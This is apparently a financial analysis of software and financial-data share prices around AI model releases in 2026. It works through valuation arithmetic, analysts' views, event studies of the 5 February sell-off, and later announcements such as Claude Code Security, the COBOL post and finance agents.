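In February, neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow had reported losing customers to AI. A fall in their shares could still be reasonable, because in the textbook formula for share prices, a small cut in expected growth lowers the price steeply. The table applies the formula to a company that will produce a cash flow of 100 next year and whose investors want a 10% return.

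| | Growth of 5% | Growth of 3% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow in year 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Cash flow in year 2 | 105 | 103 | −2% |
| Cash flow in year 5 | 122 | 113 | −7% |
| Cash flow in year 10 | 155 | 130 | −16% |
| Value today | 2,000 | 1,430 | −29% |

The price drops by 29% at once, but the company's cash flow in the fifth year is only 7% lower than it would have been. An outsider would have trouble telling such a small shortfall from an ordinary slowdown. Several quarters of good results therefore cannot rule out the shortfall investors expected, and the fall in the price is not evidence for it.

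Long contracts support share prices less than one might expect. JPMorgan analysts argued in February that multiyear contracts and high switching costs would protect established companies in the near term, as Bove (2026) reported in *Investor Dan Ives says the tech selloff that has been spooking markets*. But with growth of 5%, the first three years of cash flow make up only 13% of a company's value, so even contracts that guaranteed all of that cash flow would leave the other 87% uncertain.

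Investors may sell without being convinced of any particular forecast. If they see a 25% chance that the company will become worthless and otherwise expect 5% growth, its value falls from 2,000 to 1,500. If they still expect 5% growth but are less sure of it, and so want a return of 11% instead of 10%, its value falls to 1,667.

### What analysts said in February

Steve Koenig, an analyst at the bank Macquarie, told clients that concern about software companies had grown from their seat-based business models to "more general existential risk perceptions", according to Pedone in *Software stocks fall for an eighth straight day*. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said Anthropic's launches were making investors reconsider how soon AI might disrupt these businesses, because the new tools "perform tasks that used to take people far longer to execute".

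Koenig and Luria were both describing investors' fears, and neither recommended selling the whole sector. Koenig saw less risk in core software for areas such as personnel and IT, where the work has to comply with company policies. Luria thought it was a good time to buy shares in companies that would adapt well to AI, and named Microsoft, ServiceNow, Snowflake and Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems.

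The data-analysis company Palantir made a much stronger claim. On its earnings call on 2 February, chief executive Alex Karp and chief technology officer Shyam Sankar argued that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many SaaS companies could become irrelevant (Fortune, 2026). Palantir sells AI software to the large organisations that buy from those companies, so it would gain if they believed this.

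Gartner disagreed on the day the two models came out. "Predictions of the death of SaaS and enterprise applications are premature," its analysts wrote. They thought Cowork and its plug-ins might disrupt individual office tasks but could not replace the applications that run a company's critical operations. By July Gartner was calling the change "less an apocalypse and more of a metamorphosis". Its estimate of $234 billion that month is consistent with its February view, because a company can keep an application and pay less for it.

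Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush was the best-known optimist. He wrote that share prices reflected an "Armageddon scenario" that was far from reality. Large organisations have established ways of working that they cannot change quickly, and Ives expected many to put off moving to AI until it posed less risk to their data. He also thought newcomers and programs built in-house would struggle against companies like Salesforce, which has "decades of data" and its customers' trust.

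Most of Ives's reasons concern how quickly customers could leave. They make it unlikely that customers will leave in 2026 or 2027, but moving their data could seem less risky to customers as the tools improve. The accumulated data and trust he cites are a more lasting advantage. They mainly protect vendors from being replaced, and offer little protection against customers that stay but buy fewer seats.

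### Bank of America's objection

On 3 February, Bank of America analysts led by Vivek Arya argued that investors were acting on contradictory fears. Investors were selling chip makers' shares because they feared that spending on AI would bring poor returns and dry up, and software shares because they feared that AI would be useful enough to make existing software obsolete. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once," the analysts wrote, according to *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense, BofA says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

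Even if the two outcomes exclude each other, investors can reasonably fear both because they do not know which will happen. For example, AI might have a 30% chance of disappointing, which would halve the value of chip shares, and a 30% chance of ruining software companies, which would halve the value of theirs. In the remaining 40% of cases, both would keep their full value. A share in either group with a full value of 100 would then be worth 85. Lichtenberg similarly answered that investors "discount future cash flows, not conceptual coherence".

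The two outcomes can also occur together if competition passes the gains to customers. For example, agents might take over a job for which a company paid $1.2 million a year in software fees, and competition among AI suppliers might push the price down to $200,000, barely above the cost of the computing. The software vendor would lose $1.2 million a year, the customer would save $1 million, and the investors who paid for the data centres would earn almost nothing, even though the AI was very useful.

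Arya's objection is strongest for the chip makers it was meant to defend. If agents replace business software on a large scale, somebody must buy chips to run them, whether or not the buyer makes a profit. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* extends the objection to the large cloud companies and assumes that widespread replacement would bring them "extraordinary returns". They would earn such returns only if they could keep their prices well above their costs. The same post put direct revenue from AI services at roughly $25 billion a year, against more than $400 billion of annual spending on infrastructure.

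### What two rival suppliers change

Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI affects how the gains from AI are divided. A company far ahead of its rivals could release models when it liked and charge a high price, but these two are nearly equal, so each risks losing customers if it waits or charges too much. OpenAI followed GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.4 in March, and Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts the same month. Competition is probably part of the reason, though either might have happened without a close rival.

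Prices for a given level of ability were already falling quickly. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks in Aider, a programming benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. Cheap models make it easier for customers to build their own software and for start-ups to enter the market. They also reduce the cost to Salesforce or Thomson Reuters of offering AI features, which makes usage fees more profitable.

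Software companies benefit most from having a choice of AI supplier. Klotz argued that a company can change its AI supplier more easily than its business applications, because several suppliers offer similar models and the code it has already written still works. If Anthropic raised its prices sharply, a software company could move to OpenAI. This was not yet fully true on 5 February, when GPT-5.3-Codex was unavailable through the API. Having a choice also does little to protect software companies if both suppliers start selling competing applications.

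OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong financial reason to do so. OpenAI's funding round in March valued it at $852 billion, and Anthropic's in May valued it at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated the annual revenue each company would need in ten years' time to justify those valuations. The answer depends heavily on the return investors want and on the share of revenue left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment.

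| Return investors want | Share of revenue left as cash | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |

In both cases the companies start out losing cash, and their cash flow grows by 2% a year after the tenth year. Even the easier case requires OpenAI's revenue to grow by 31% a year for a decade and Anthropic's by 23%. About three quarters of the value in the harder case comes from after the first decade, so the calculation is as sensitive to distant growth as the price of a software share is. Peterson treated the valuations as targets and did not claim to know what investors expected.

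Peterson estimated that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring in $52.8 billion a year, about 7% of the lower total of $733 billion. If every year Anthropic and OpenAI took from software companies the whole $234 billion that Gartner considers exposed, they would still have less than a third of that total. They would need to earn most of the rest from much heavier use of their models or from other businesses, such as charging for completed work, selling advertising and taking a share in new drugs.

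Low prices make these targets harder to reach unless use grows enough to compensate. According to figures Peterson cites from Vercel, a cloud company, its customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. A price war would also reduce the share of revenue left as cash. To give investors a 15% return, OpenAI needs annual revenue of $797 billion if it keeps 40% of it as cash, and $1.32 trillion if it keeps 25%.

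## Share prices on 5 and 6 February 2026

The software fund lost 5.0% on Thursday 5 February and regained more than half of that on Friday. Anthropic and OpenAI released their models in the early afternoon, New York time, so only about the last three hours of Thursday's trading could have been a reaction to them. The clearest reaction was in companies that sell financial data. FactSet fell by as much as 10% after Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 and closed about 7% down.

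Some accounts mix intraday and closing prices. Nolan, for example, reported that FactSet fell 10% without mentioning that this was the day's low. Nolan also wrote that the new model had spooked investors on Friday, when the market was rising.

### Software shares through Thursday

Software shares looked calm before the market opened, according to Reuters' *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026). Reuters then updated its story several times, and the versions give a rough record of the day. Reporter Medha Singh's morning version, *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption*, has prices from some time after the London market closed at 11:30 a.m. New York time. Singh and Ahmed's *US software shares sink further on mounting fears over AI disruption* (2026) is time-stamped about 3:30 p.m., though its prices may be older.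 The last row of the table comes from Singh and Ahmed's closing version.

| Time in New York | S&P 500 software and services index | ServiceNow | Salesforce | Microsoft | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open | – | +0.1% | −0.2% | −1.8% | – |
| Morning | −1.8% | −2.6% | −2.6% | −2.6% | −2.5% |
| After 11:30 a.m. | −2.8% | −4% | −3.3% | −2.6% | −4.9% |
| 3:30 p.m. or earlier | −3.1% | −6% | −5% | −3% | −9% |
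| Close | −4.6% | −7.6% | −4.7% | −5% | −5.6% |

The index was already down 1.8% in the morning, when OpenAI's Frontier platform was public but neither model was.

Thomson Reuters reported quarterly results largely in line with analysts' estimates and raised its dividend by 10%. Its shares rose at first, then fell by as much as 9% and closed 5.6% down. This was consistent with the view of Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, who told Reuters that near-term results would in many cases be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk".

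By the close, 102 of the 114 stocks in the software fund had fallen, according to Pedone. The fund had lost about 19% in eight trading days, its worst run of that length in almost six years.

### Financial-data shares after the Claude release

Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly came out at 12:45 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026) appeared at 1:14 p.m. According to the full text, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, FactSet fell by as much as 10% after the release, and S&P Global, Moody's and Nasdaq "all turned sharply lower". S&P Global and Moody's rate the credit of companies and governments and sell financial data. Nasdaq runs the stock exchange of that name and also sells data.

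*Anthropic's New Model Can Run Financial Analyses. Financial Data Stocks Tumble* (Wolf, 2026) reported at 1:26 p.m. that FactSet was down 9.1%, S&P Global 4.2%, Nasdaq 3.7% and Moody's 3.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had been public for about 40 minutes, too short a time for anyone to test it on an analyst's work, so investors were reacting to Anthropic's description of the model or to headlines about it.

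All four shares then seem to have recovered a little. According to Pedone, FactSet closed down about 7%, and S&P Global and Nasdaq roughly 3% each. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic Is a market mover and its latest upgrade supercharges financial analysis* gives nearly the same figures for FactSet and S&P Global, and puts Moody's fall at 0.7%. FactSet's move from 9.1% down to 7% down means it rose about 2.3% (0.930 / 0.909 = 1.023) while the software fund was falling.

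This is the best evidence that either model moved share prices. The shares fell soon after the announcement, Anthropic had emphasised financial research, and the companies sell the data and tools that analysts use for it. But neither Wolf nor Bloomberg gives FactSet's price just before 12:45 p.m., so some of its fall may have come earlier in the day.

### The software fund's slide in the afternoon

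The fund's fall is harder to interpret. Benzinga's *Software's Freefall Continues, Bitcoin Dips To 16-Month Lows* (2026), published at 1:15 p.m., reports that the fund was down only 1.9%. That figure is probably from about 12:52 p.m., the time the article gives for the main share indexes. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was then down 0.6%.

Most of the fund's fall therefore came after that point. Its loss grew from 1.9% to 5.0%, a further drop of 3.2% (0.950 / 0.981 = 0.968). Over the same hours the S&P 500 lost another 0.6%, to close 1.23% down, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026). About two thirds of the fund's underperformance against the index that day came after the models were released.

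That timing fits a reaction to the models, but also other explanations. *After Hours Report* (2026), a daily market summary from Briefing.com, describes technology shares climbing back towards their opening levels around midday and then falling steadily all afternoon. The launches came near the top of this short recovery, and shares might have fallen again without them.

The fund's price also moved differently from FactSet's, which dropped quickly and then rose. If the prices in Reuters' 3:30 p.m. version were current, about a third of the software index's fall came in the last half-hour of trading. Investors who thought Claude Opus 4.6 had made software companies less valuable had no obvious reason to wait that long. Some may have been selling technology shares before Amazon's results, which were due after the close.

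Bitcoin fell in the same hours. Benzinga reported it down 9% at $66,000, and Reuters' closing report later put it down 13% at $62,890. According to Benzinga, the biggest losers among software shares were Strategy, Mara and CleanSpark, whose businesses depend on bitcoin and whose shares each fell about 12%. If the fund holds such companies, part of its loss was unrelated to software.

### Friday's rebound

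The fund rose about 3.4% on Friday, from $79.53 to $82.20, according to Options Analysis Suite's *IGV Options History* (2026). By these prices, which differ slightly from the official closes, it fell 5.2% on Thursday. On Monday 9 February it was at $85.00, higher than on the evening before the launches.

Nearly everything rose on Friday. The S&P 500 gained 2%, its best day since May, and the Dow Jones index passed 50,000 for the first time (Choe, 2026, *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time*). Chip makers led the gains, with Nvidia up 7.8%, because Amazon had announced about $200 billion of investment for the year, much of it for AI. Amazon fell 5.6% because investors doubted that the spending would pay off. Bitcoin climbed back above $70,000, and the company Strategy rose 26%.

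Nothing learned on Friday made the two models look weaker, so a lasting loss of confidence in software companies would not explain the rebound. The rebound suggests that much of Thursday's selling was temporary. There could still be a smaller lasting effect, since a rise across the whole market can hide one, and the fund's recovery is little evidence about FactSet.

London closed more than an hour before Claude Opus 4.6 came out on Thursday, so its share prices offer another comparison. London Stock Exchange Group ended that day up 5.5% after good results from Tradeweb, a trading company it controls, according to MoneyAM (2026). RELX and the British accounting-software company Sage also gained more than 2%. *European data, analytics stocks fall after week of heavy selling* (Raitano, 2026) reports that when trading resumed on Friday morning, London Stock Exchange Group fell 4.5%, RELX 4% and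 Sage 3.2%. Later that day London Stock Exchange Group was down only 1.5%, but RELX was still down 4%, according to MoneyAM.

These falls are consistent with investors in data companies worrying about the new models, but overnight those investors had also seen the American market drop and Amazon announce its spending plan. Raitano named both AI models and the technology companies' spending as reasons.

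### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's move is due to a piece of news. It compares the share's actual return with the return one would have expected without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return and M is the return of a benchmark, such as the S&P 500. β is how far the share usually moves when the benchmark moves by 1%, and α is its usual return when the benchmark does not move. Researchers estimate α and β from prices in the months before the event. α is close to zero for a single day, so if β is 1, the formula gives about R − M.

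FactSet fell 7% on Thursday and the S&P 500 fell 1.2%, so FactSet's abnormal return was −7 − (−1.2) = −5.8%, or about −6%. The choice of β hardly affects this result, because the market moved so little. The abnormal return is −6.4% with a β of 0.5 and −5.2% with a β of 1.5.

The choice of benchmark matters much more. Against the software fund, FactSet's abnormal return was −7% − (−5%) = −2%. The next table shows the same calculation for other companies, using closing prices and a β of 1.

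| Company | Return on 5 February | Abnormal return against the S&P 500 | Abnormal return against the software fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | −7.6% | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| FactSet | about −7% | about −6% | about −2% |
| Thomson Reuters | −5.6% | −4.4% | −0.6% |
| Microsoft | −5.0% | −3.7% | about 0% |
| Salesforce | −4.7% | −3.5% | +0.3% |
| S&P Global | about −3% | about −2% | about +2% |
| Nasdaq | about −3% | about −2% | about +2% |

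Either benchmark can give a misleading estimate of the launches' effect on FactSet. If the launches pushed down the whole software sector, the fund's 5% loss already includes part of their effect, and subtracting it understates the effect on FactSet. The comparison with the S&P 500 overstates the effect if investors were selling software shares, including FactSet, for other reasons. FactSet is also not in the fund and may not normally follow it one for one. If FactSet usually moves half as much as the fund, its abnormal return against the fund is −4.5%.

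S&P Global and Nasdaq appear in the headlines about the Claude release, yet both did better than the software fund that day. ServiceNow had a larger abnormal return than FactSet on both measures, although neither Wolf nor Bloomberg connected it with the new model. The size of an abnormal return is not enough to establish its cause. The argument that Claude Opus 4.6 caused FactSet's fall depends on when the shares fell and what kind of company FactSet is.

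An event study also assumes that no other news about the company came out at the same time. This seems to hold for FactSet. It announced a dividend that day, but this was its regular quarterly dividend of $1.10 a share (FactSet, 2026).

### Whether the falls were unusual for that week

Researchers normally compare an abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily variation, because a 2% gap means little for a share that often moves by 3%. For the software fund, the result of this comparison depends heavily on what one counts as ordinary.

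Over the 20 trading days to Wednesday 4 February, the fund's annualized volatility was 30.3%, according to Options Analysis Suite. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of 1.9%. Thursday's 5% fall was 2.6 times that, and a move that large is rare.

But by Wednesday evening investors already expected larger moves. Options are contracts that cost more when traders expect bigger swings, and the prices of options on the fund implied a volatility of 44.5% a year, or 2.8% a day. Thursday's fall was 1.8 times that daily figure, which is large but not extraordinary.

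FactSet's daily closing prices alone also don't show that the new model affected its shares. FactSet trailed the fund by 2 points on Thursday, but it had trailed by about 6 points on Tuesday, two days before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The sharp drop soon after the announcement is much stronger evidence of an effect.

### Other news on Thursday

Investors had many other reasons to sell. On Wednesday evening Alphabet, Google's parent company, had announced plans to spend $175–185 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, which could double its capital spending. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026) treated this as the main cause of Thursday's losses. Alphabet and its large rivals were together expected to spend more than $500 billion that year, and investors wanted stronger signs that this spending was raising profits.

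Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 5% in the morning but recovered to close 0.6% down, so its spending plan is a poor explanation for an afternoon slide in software. The plan may have done more harm to Microsoft, which also has large AI spending plans, and through Microsoft to the software fund. Pedone's report includes a headline that Microsoft's shares had "lost a big fan" after Alphabet's results.

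The labour market also looked weaker. New claims for unemployment benefit rose to 231,000 in the last week of January, while Briefing.com had forecast 210,000. Job openings fell to 6.5 million in December, the fewest in more than five years. Weak data can hurt shares by lowering expected profits or help them by bringing down interest rates. The yield on ten-year government bonds did fall that day, from 4.28% to 4.21%. Lower rates normally support companies whose profits lie far in the future, such as software companies, so interest rates cannot explain why software did worse than the market.

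Forced selling is a better explanation for falls in assets as different as software shares, silver and bitcoin. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares must repay part of the loan, or put up more collateral, when their price drops. To raise the money, the investor may have to sell whatever is easiest to sell, even if there is no bad news about it. If many investors own the same assets, sales by some push down prices for the rest and force more sales. Traders told Reuters that this had been happening for weeks. On Thursday silver lost about 9%, and the Cboe Volatility Index, which measures how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move, closed at its highest level since November.

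Software shares were especially exposed. Singh and Ahmed reported that hedge funds had recently cut their holdings sharply, and that for three months other investors had been increasing their bets on further falls. Dave Harrison Smith of the investment firm Bailard called the mood "a sell-everything mindset".

Forced selling could also have made a modest reaction to the models much larger. If some investors sold because of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lower prices then forced others to sell, the model was part of the cause, even though most sellers had no view about it.

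The main closing reports barely mentioned the new models. Singh and Ahmed mentioned Anthropic's legal plug-in but neither model, and the market commentary in *After Hours Report* did not mention Anthropic or OpenAI. Pedone named Claude Opus 4.6, but only as "one issue" weighing on financial-data shares. Reporters often guess why shares moved, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the launches had little effect, but they do show that the launches were not the obvious story of the day.

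### Two launches 15 minutes apart

Because GPT-5.3-Codex followed at about 1 p.m., the one abnormal return that an event study produces for the period combines at least two effects:

abnormal return = effect of Claude Opus 4.6 + effect of GPT-5.3-Codex + everything else

An abnormal return of −6% could mean −6% and 0%, or −3% and −3%, and prices for the whole day cannot distinguish between them.

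Minute-by-minute prices would help a little in separating the effects of the two releases. If FactSet's shares had started to fall by 12:55 p.m., GPT-5.3-Codex could not have started the fall. But investors do not all hear news at once. Bloomberg's story about the Claude release appeared at 1:14 p.m., when both models were out, so anyone who sold after reading it could have known about both.

Another approach is to look for companies that only one of the models threatened. FactSet comes close, because Anthropic emphasised financial research while OpenAI emphasised programming. But OpenAI also advertised its model for slides, spreadsheets and data analysis, so the overlap was considerable. A company that sells tools to programmers would be no better for testing the effect of GPT-5.3-Codex, because both models write software.

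The press connected the falls in financial-data shares with Anthropic alone. Nolan wrote that OpenAI "also put pressure on stocks" with its release, but named no company whose shares fell because of it. Bloomberg's story described the update to Codex but linked no share to it, and neither Wolf nor Pedone mentioned OpenAI. This evidence does not link any particular fall to GPT-5.3-Codex. The release may still have affected share prices, for example by adding to a general fear that such tools were improving quickly, but nobody has shown that it did.

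### Estimates of the total loss

Published estimates of how much value the sell-off destroyed range from $285 billion to $2 trillion. They mostly differ because they cover different periods.

The lowest estimates are for a single day. Fortune reported that technology shares lost $300 billion on Tuesday 3 February, and the often-quoted $285 billion is probably another count for that day. Reuters found that companies in the S&P 500 software and services index lost more than $800 billion over the six sessions that ended on Wednesday 4 February, which fits the figure of $830 billion. After Thursday's fall, Reuters raised its total to about $1 trillion.

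The $2 trillion figure comes from JPMorgan analysts quoted in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull market* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards wrote that software companies had lost this amount "last week", but the analysts measured the fall from the sector's peak, within a 12-month period. Over that time software shares had dropped 34%.

| Estimate | Shares covered | Period | Source |
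|---|---|---|---|
| $285–300 billion | Technology and related shares | 3 February | Fortune (for $300 billion) |
| $800–830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 4 February | Reuters (for "more than $800 billion") |
| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies | From the peak to early February | JPMorgan, in Edwards |

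The trillion-dollar loss is the one writers most often blame on Anthropic, but that total counts losses from two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins. More than a third of it is the $357 billion that Microsoft's shareholders lost on 29 January, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

The software index had fallen 13% in a week, a loss of just over $800 billion, according to iTiger's *'Software-mageddon' leaves investors bargain-hunting but wary*, a copy of a Reuters analysis. That implies its companies were worth about $6.2 trillion before the fall and $5.4 trillion after it. By a rough estimate, Thursday's 4.6% drop alone would have cost their shareholders about $250 billion, a quarter of the trillion dollars. Some of that was lost before either Anthropic or OpenAI had released its model.

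## Share prices around other AI releases

Shares fell sharply after several more Anthropic announcements between February and May 2026, though software shares rallied after an announcement on 24 February. FactSet's shares reacted strongly more than once, which makes it more likely that Claude Opus 4.6 caused their fall on 5 February. There is much less evidence that new models regularly push down software shares as a group. The broadest study of model releases covers the whole American stock market, and no published study seems to isolate software companies.

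### Selling in mid-February

The software fund rebounded for three trading days after 5 February. It then fell to new lows, according to FXStreet's *Despite NASDAQ sell-off, software stocks recoup losses on Thursday*.

On Thursday 12 February the S&P 500 dropped 1.6%. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that worries about AI were spreading from software to other industries and to the bond market. Strategists at the bank UBS expected AI to cause more defaults among companies with low credit ratings, which could make borrowing more expensive even for strong companies.

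Shares in AppLovin, whose software helps app developers sell advertising, fell 19.7% that day even though its profit had beaten analysts' expectations. Equinix, which runs data centres, rose 10.4% even though its results had fallen short. Investors were apparently sorting companies into winners and losers from AI, with little regard for their latest quarterly results. Cisco's 12.3% fall fits this pattern less well, because the company had warned of lower profit margins. Choe did not attribute the day's selling to any new AI product.

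Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, from its cheaper line of models, on Tuesday 17 February. It said the model could do office work that had previously required an Opus model. Kollmann (2026), in *Anthropic Has Another New Model*, called the release "another blow to software companies" but didn't report any share-price move that day. If cheap, capable models threaten software companies, this release should have mattered about as much as Claude Opus 4.6, but there is no good evidence that it affected any company's share price.

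### Claude Code Security and the COBOL announcement

On Friday 20 February, Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that searches code for security flaws and suggests fixes for a person to approve. CrowdStrike closed almost 8% down and Cloudflare a little over 8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). Okta lost more than 9%. JFrog, which helps companies manage and secure the software they release, lost nearly 25%, according to *AI-Driven Code Analysis* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

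Most of these companies mainly sell products other than code scanners. CrowdStrike detects attackers in running systems, and Okta manages logins. Barclays analysts said the sell-off "seems incongruent" and did not regard the tool as a competitor to any company they covered, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). CSIS also thought investors had confused checking code with the much wider cybersecurity business.

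OpenAI had introduced Aardvark, a tool with many of the same abilities, about four months earlier. If such tools seriously threatened CrowdStrike, investors could have worked that out in the autumn. They were probably quicker to sell in February because they had just seen legal and software shares fall sharply.

Some of the falls also had causes other than AI. Palo Alto Networks shares fell over 10% that week, but the company had reported weak results a few days before the announcement (Asianet Newsable, *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*).

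On Monday 23 February, Anthropic published a post about using Claude Code to modernise COBOL programs, which many banks run on IBM computers. Anthropic said teams could now do this "in quarters instead of years". IBM's shares fell 13.2%, their steepest daily drop since October 2000 (Thomas, 2026, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*). Claude Code was already on sale, so investors were reacting to a description of what an existing product could do.

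The software fund lost nearly 5% the same day, and cybersecurity shares kept falling. Another possible cause was a report Citrini Research published on Sunday, which argued that AI would let most big businesses build their own software, and that this would push down the prices software companies could charge. FXStreet attributed most of Monday's falls in well-known software shares to the report. The report is a less convincing explanation for IBM's fall, because IBM fell much further than the fund on the day Anthropic wrote about a business IBM depends on.

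*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a small event study of this episode. Eight companies that maintain or modernise old systems, including IBM and Accenture, had an average abnormal return of −6.4% over the three trading days from 23 to 25 February. The average for the last two days was −0.9%, so about 5.5 points of the loss came on Monday 23 February. IBM's 13.2% fall that day explains only part of this, because even if all of it was abnormal, the other seven companies must have averaged about −4.4%.

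The same study gives a reason to doubt that the COBOL post explains everything. Banks, insurers and payment companies should benefit if replacing old systems becomes cheaper, but the 16 in the study also had a negative average abnormal return on Monday, of about −2.9%. The study measured abnormal returns against a benchmark of seven large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. The average abnormal return of those seven is therefore zero by construction, so the study cannot measure how far software companies themselves fell.

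### The rally of 24 February

On Tuesday 24 February Anthropic announced connectors that let Claude Cowork use other companies' programs and data. The partners included FactSet, LegalZoom, Docusign and Similarweb. S&P Global, London Stock Exchange Group and Salesforce's messaging service Slack had built plug-ins for customers they shared with Anthropic.

By early afternoon FactSet was up 6.3%, Salesforce 4.4%, Docusign 3.8% and Similarweb 3.3%, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's 'Cowork' Update Ignites Enterprise Software Stock Rally* (2026). The software fund rose by as much as 2.9% and closed up 1.9%, according to the brokerage Longport.

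The announcement also included new plug-ins for investment banking, equity research and wealth management. FactSet's customers work in these fields, and investors had sold FactSet shares on 3 February after Anthropic released plug-ins for office work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026) reported that Anthropic had created one of the new plug-ins with FactSet. Investors seem to have cared more about whether Claude's users would still need FactSet than about what Claude could do.

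Longport reported that Salesforce's gain that day widened to nearly 5.9% after an Anthropic executive mentioned that Salesforce used Claude to streamline its work.

Part of the rally may have been a rebound. After Monday's fall of nearly 5% and Tuesday's rise of 1.9%, the software fund was still about 3% lower than on Friday (0.95 × 1.019 = 0.968). Software shares also rose on Wednesday and Thursday, when commentators were arguing that many software companies would gain from AI. On Thursday, the shares rose even though the Nasdaq index was down by as much as 2%.

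### Claude Mythos and the finance agents

In early April Anthropic said it would give only about 40 companies access to its new model, Claude Mythos, because the model had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. On 9 April the S&P 500 software and services index dropped 3.1%, leaving it nearly 26% down for the year. *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (Chauhan and Carew, 2026) linked the fall to Mythos.

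Anthropic had made the announcement earlier that week, so the link is weaker than for IBM, whose shares fell on the day of the COBOL post. One market analyst also mentioned renewed worries about private credit (loans from investment firms instead of banks). Shares in the security company Zscaler fell 8.6%, but the brokerage BTIG had downgraded them.

On 5 May Anthropic released ten agents for financial work, such as drafting client presentations and reviewing financial statements. FactSet fell by as much as 8.1% after the announcement. The investment-research company Morningstar, which had been up, fell more than 3%, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026).

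FactSet has now had four large moves near Anthropic announcements.

| Date | Anthropic's announcement | FactSet's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Office plug-ins, released on 30 January | −10.5% at the close |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6, promoted for financial research | −10% at the lowest, about −7% at the close |
| 24 February | Connector and plug-in made with FactSet | +6.3% in the early afternoon |
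| 5 May | Ten agents for financial work | −8.1% at the lowest |

FactSet's shares fell when Anthropic released something that might replace FactSet's products and rose when it released something that worked with them. This pattern supports the view that Claude Opus 4.6 caused at least part of the fall on 5 February. It also suggests that investors were reacting to Anthropic's plans for finance as much as to the quality of any one model.

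### OpenAI's releases in March and April

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and smaller versions on 17 March, and more releases followed in April. None seems to have become known for a fall in software shares. This is only weak evidence that the shares did not move, because reporters had been watching Anthropic closely since February.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* covers the release of GPT-5.4 only because Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs the same day. From 4 to 6 March, the eight companies that maintain old systems had an average abnormal return of almost exactly zero. Trading in the seven large software and cloud companies was heavier than usual, but because those seven were the benchmark, the result does not show whether their shares rose or fell.

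One possible reason for the difference between the two companies is that Anthropic often aimed its products at a particular job, such as checking contracts, modernising COBOL or preparing financial documents, so investors could easily think of which shares to sell. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were general models, and neither has a well-documented effect on shares.

### Why lists of dramatic days mislead

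Press accounts of the sell-off tend to list the days when shares fell sharply after an AI announcement. They rarely include announcements after which shares barely moved, so a reader cannot tell how often a fall follows a release.

Some AI announcements would coincide with large falls in software shares by chance. On the evening of 4 February, option prices implied a typical daily move of 2.8% for the software fund. If its daily moves followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the fund would fall by at least 4.6%, as it did on 3 February, on about one day in 20. Suppose AI companies then made 30 announcements on randomly chosen days, and none affected the fund's price. On average, 1.5 announcements (30 / 20) would coincide with a fall that large, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 79% (1 − 0.95^30).

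A writer who can choose among hundreds of individual shares will find a dramatic fall even more easily. But coincidence is a poor explanation for IBM's fall, which was its largest in roughly 6,400 trading days and came on the day Anthropic published a post about one of IBM's main markets.

### Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's study of 29 releases

A better method is to list the releases first and then measure what shares did after all of them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) did this for 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. It tested whether shares in companies with more exposure to AI did better than shares in companies with less, not whether share prices fell on average.

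The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. It handled 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026, and its current traffic is about 2% of the world's AI use. Its customers are probably more technical than most AI users. But the data cover paid use of many companies' models, so they are more informative than one company's announcements.

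For each week, the researchers measured the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in the number of users. They put the three growth rates on a common scale, so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and combined them:

AI = 0.665 × tokens + 0.559 × dollars + 0.496 × users

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination capturing as much of the variation in all three as possible, in this case 56.5%. A high value means that AI use grew unusually fast that week.

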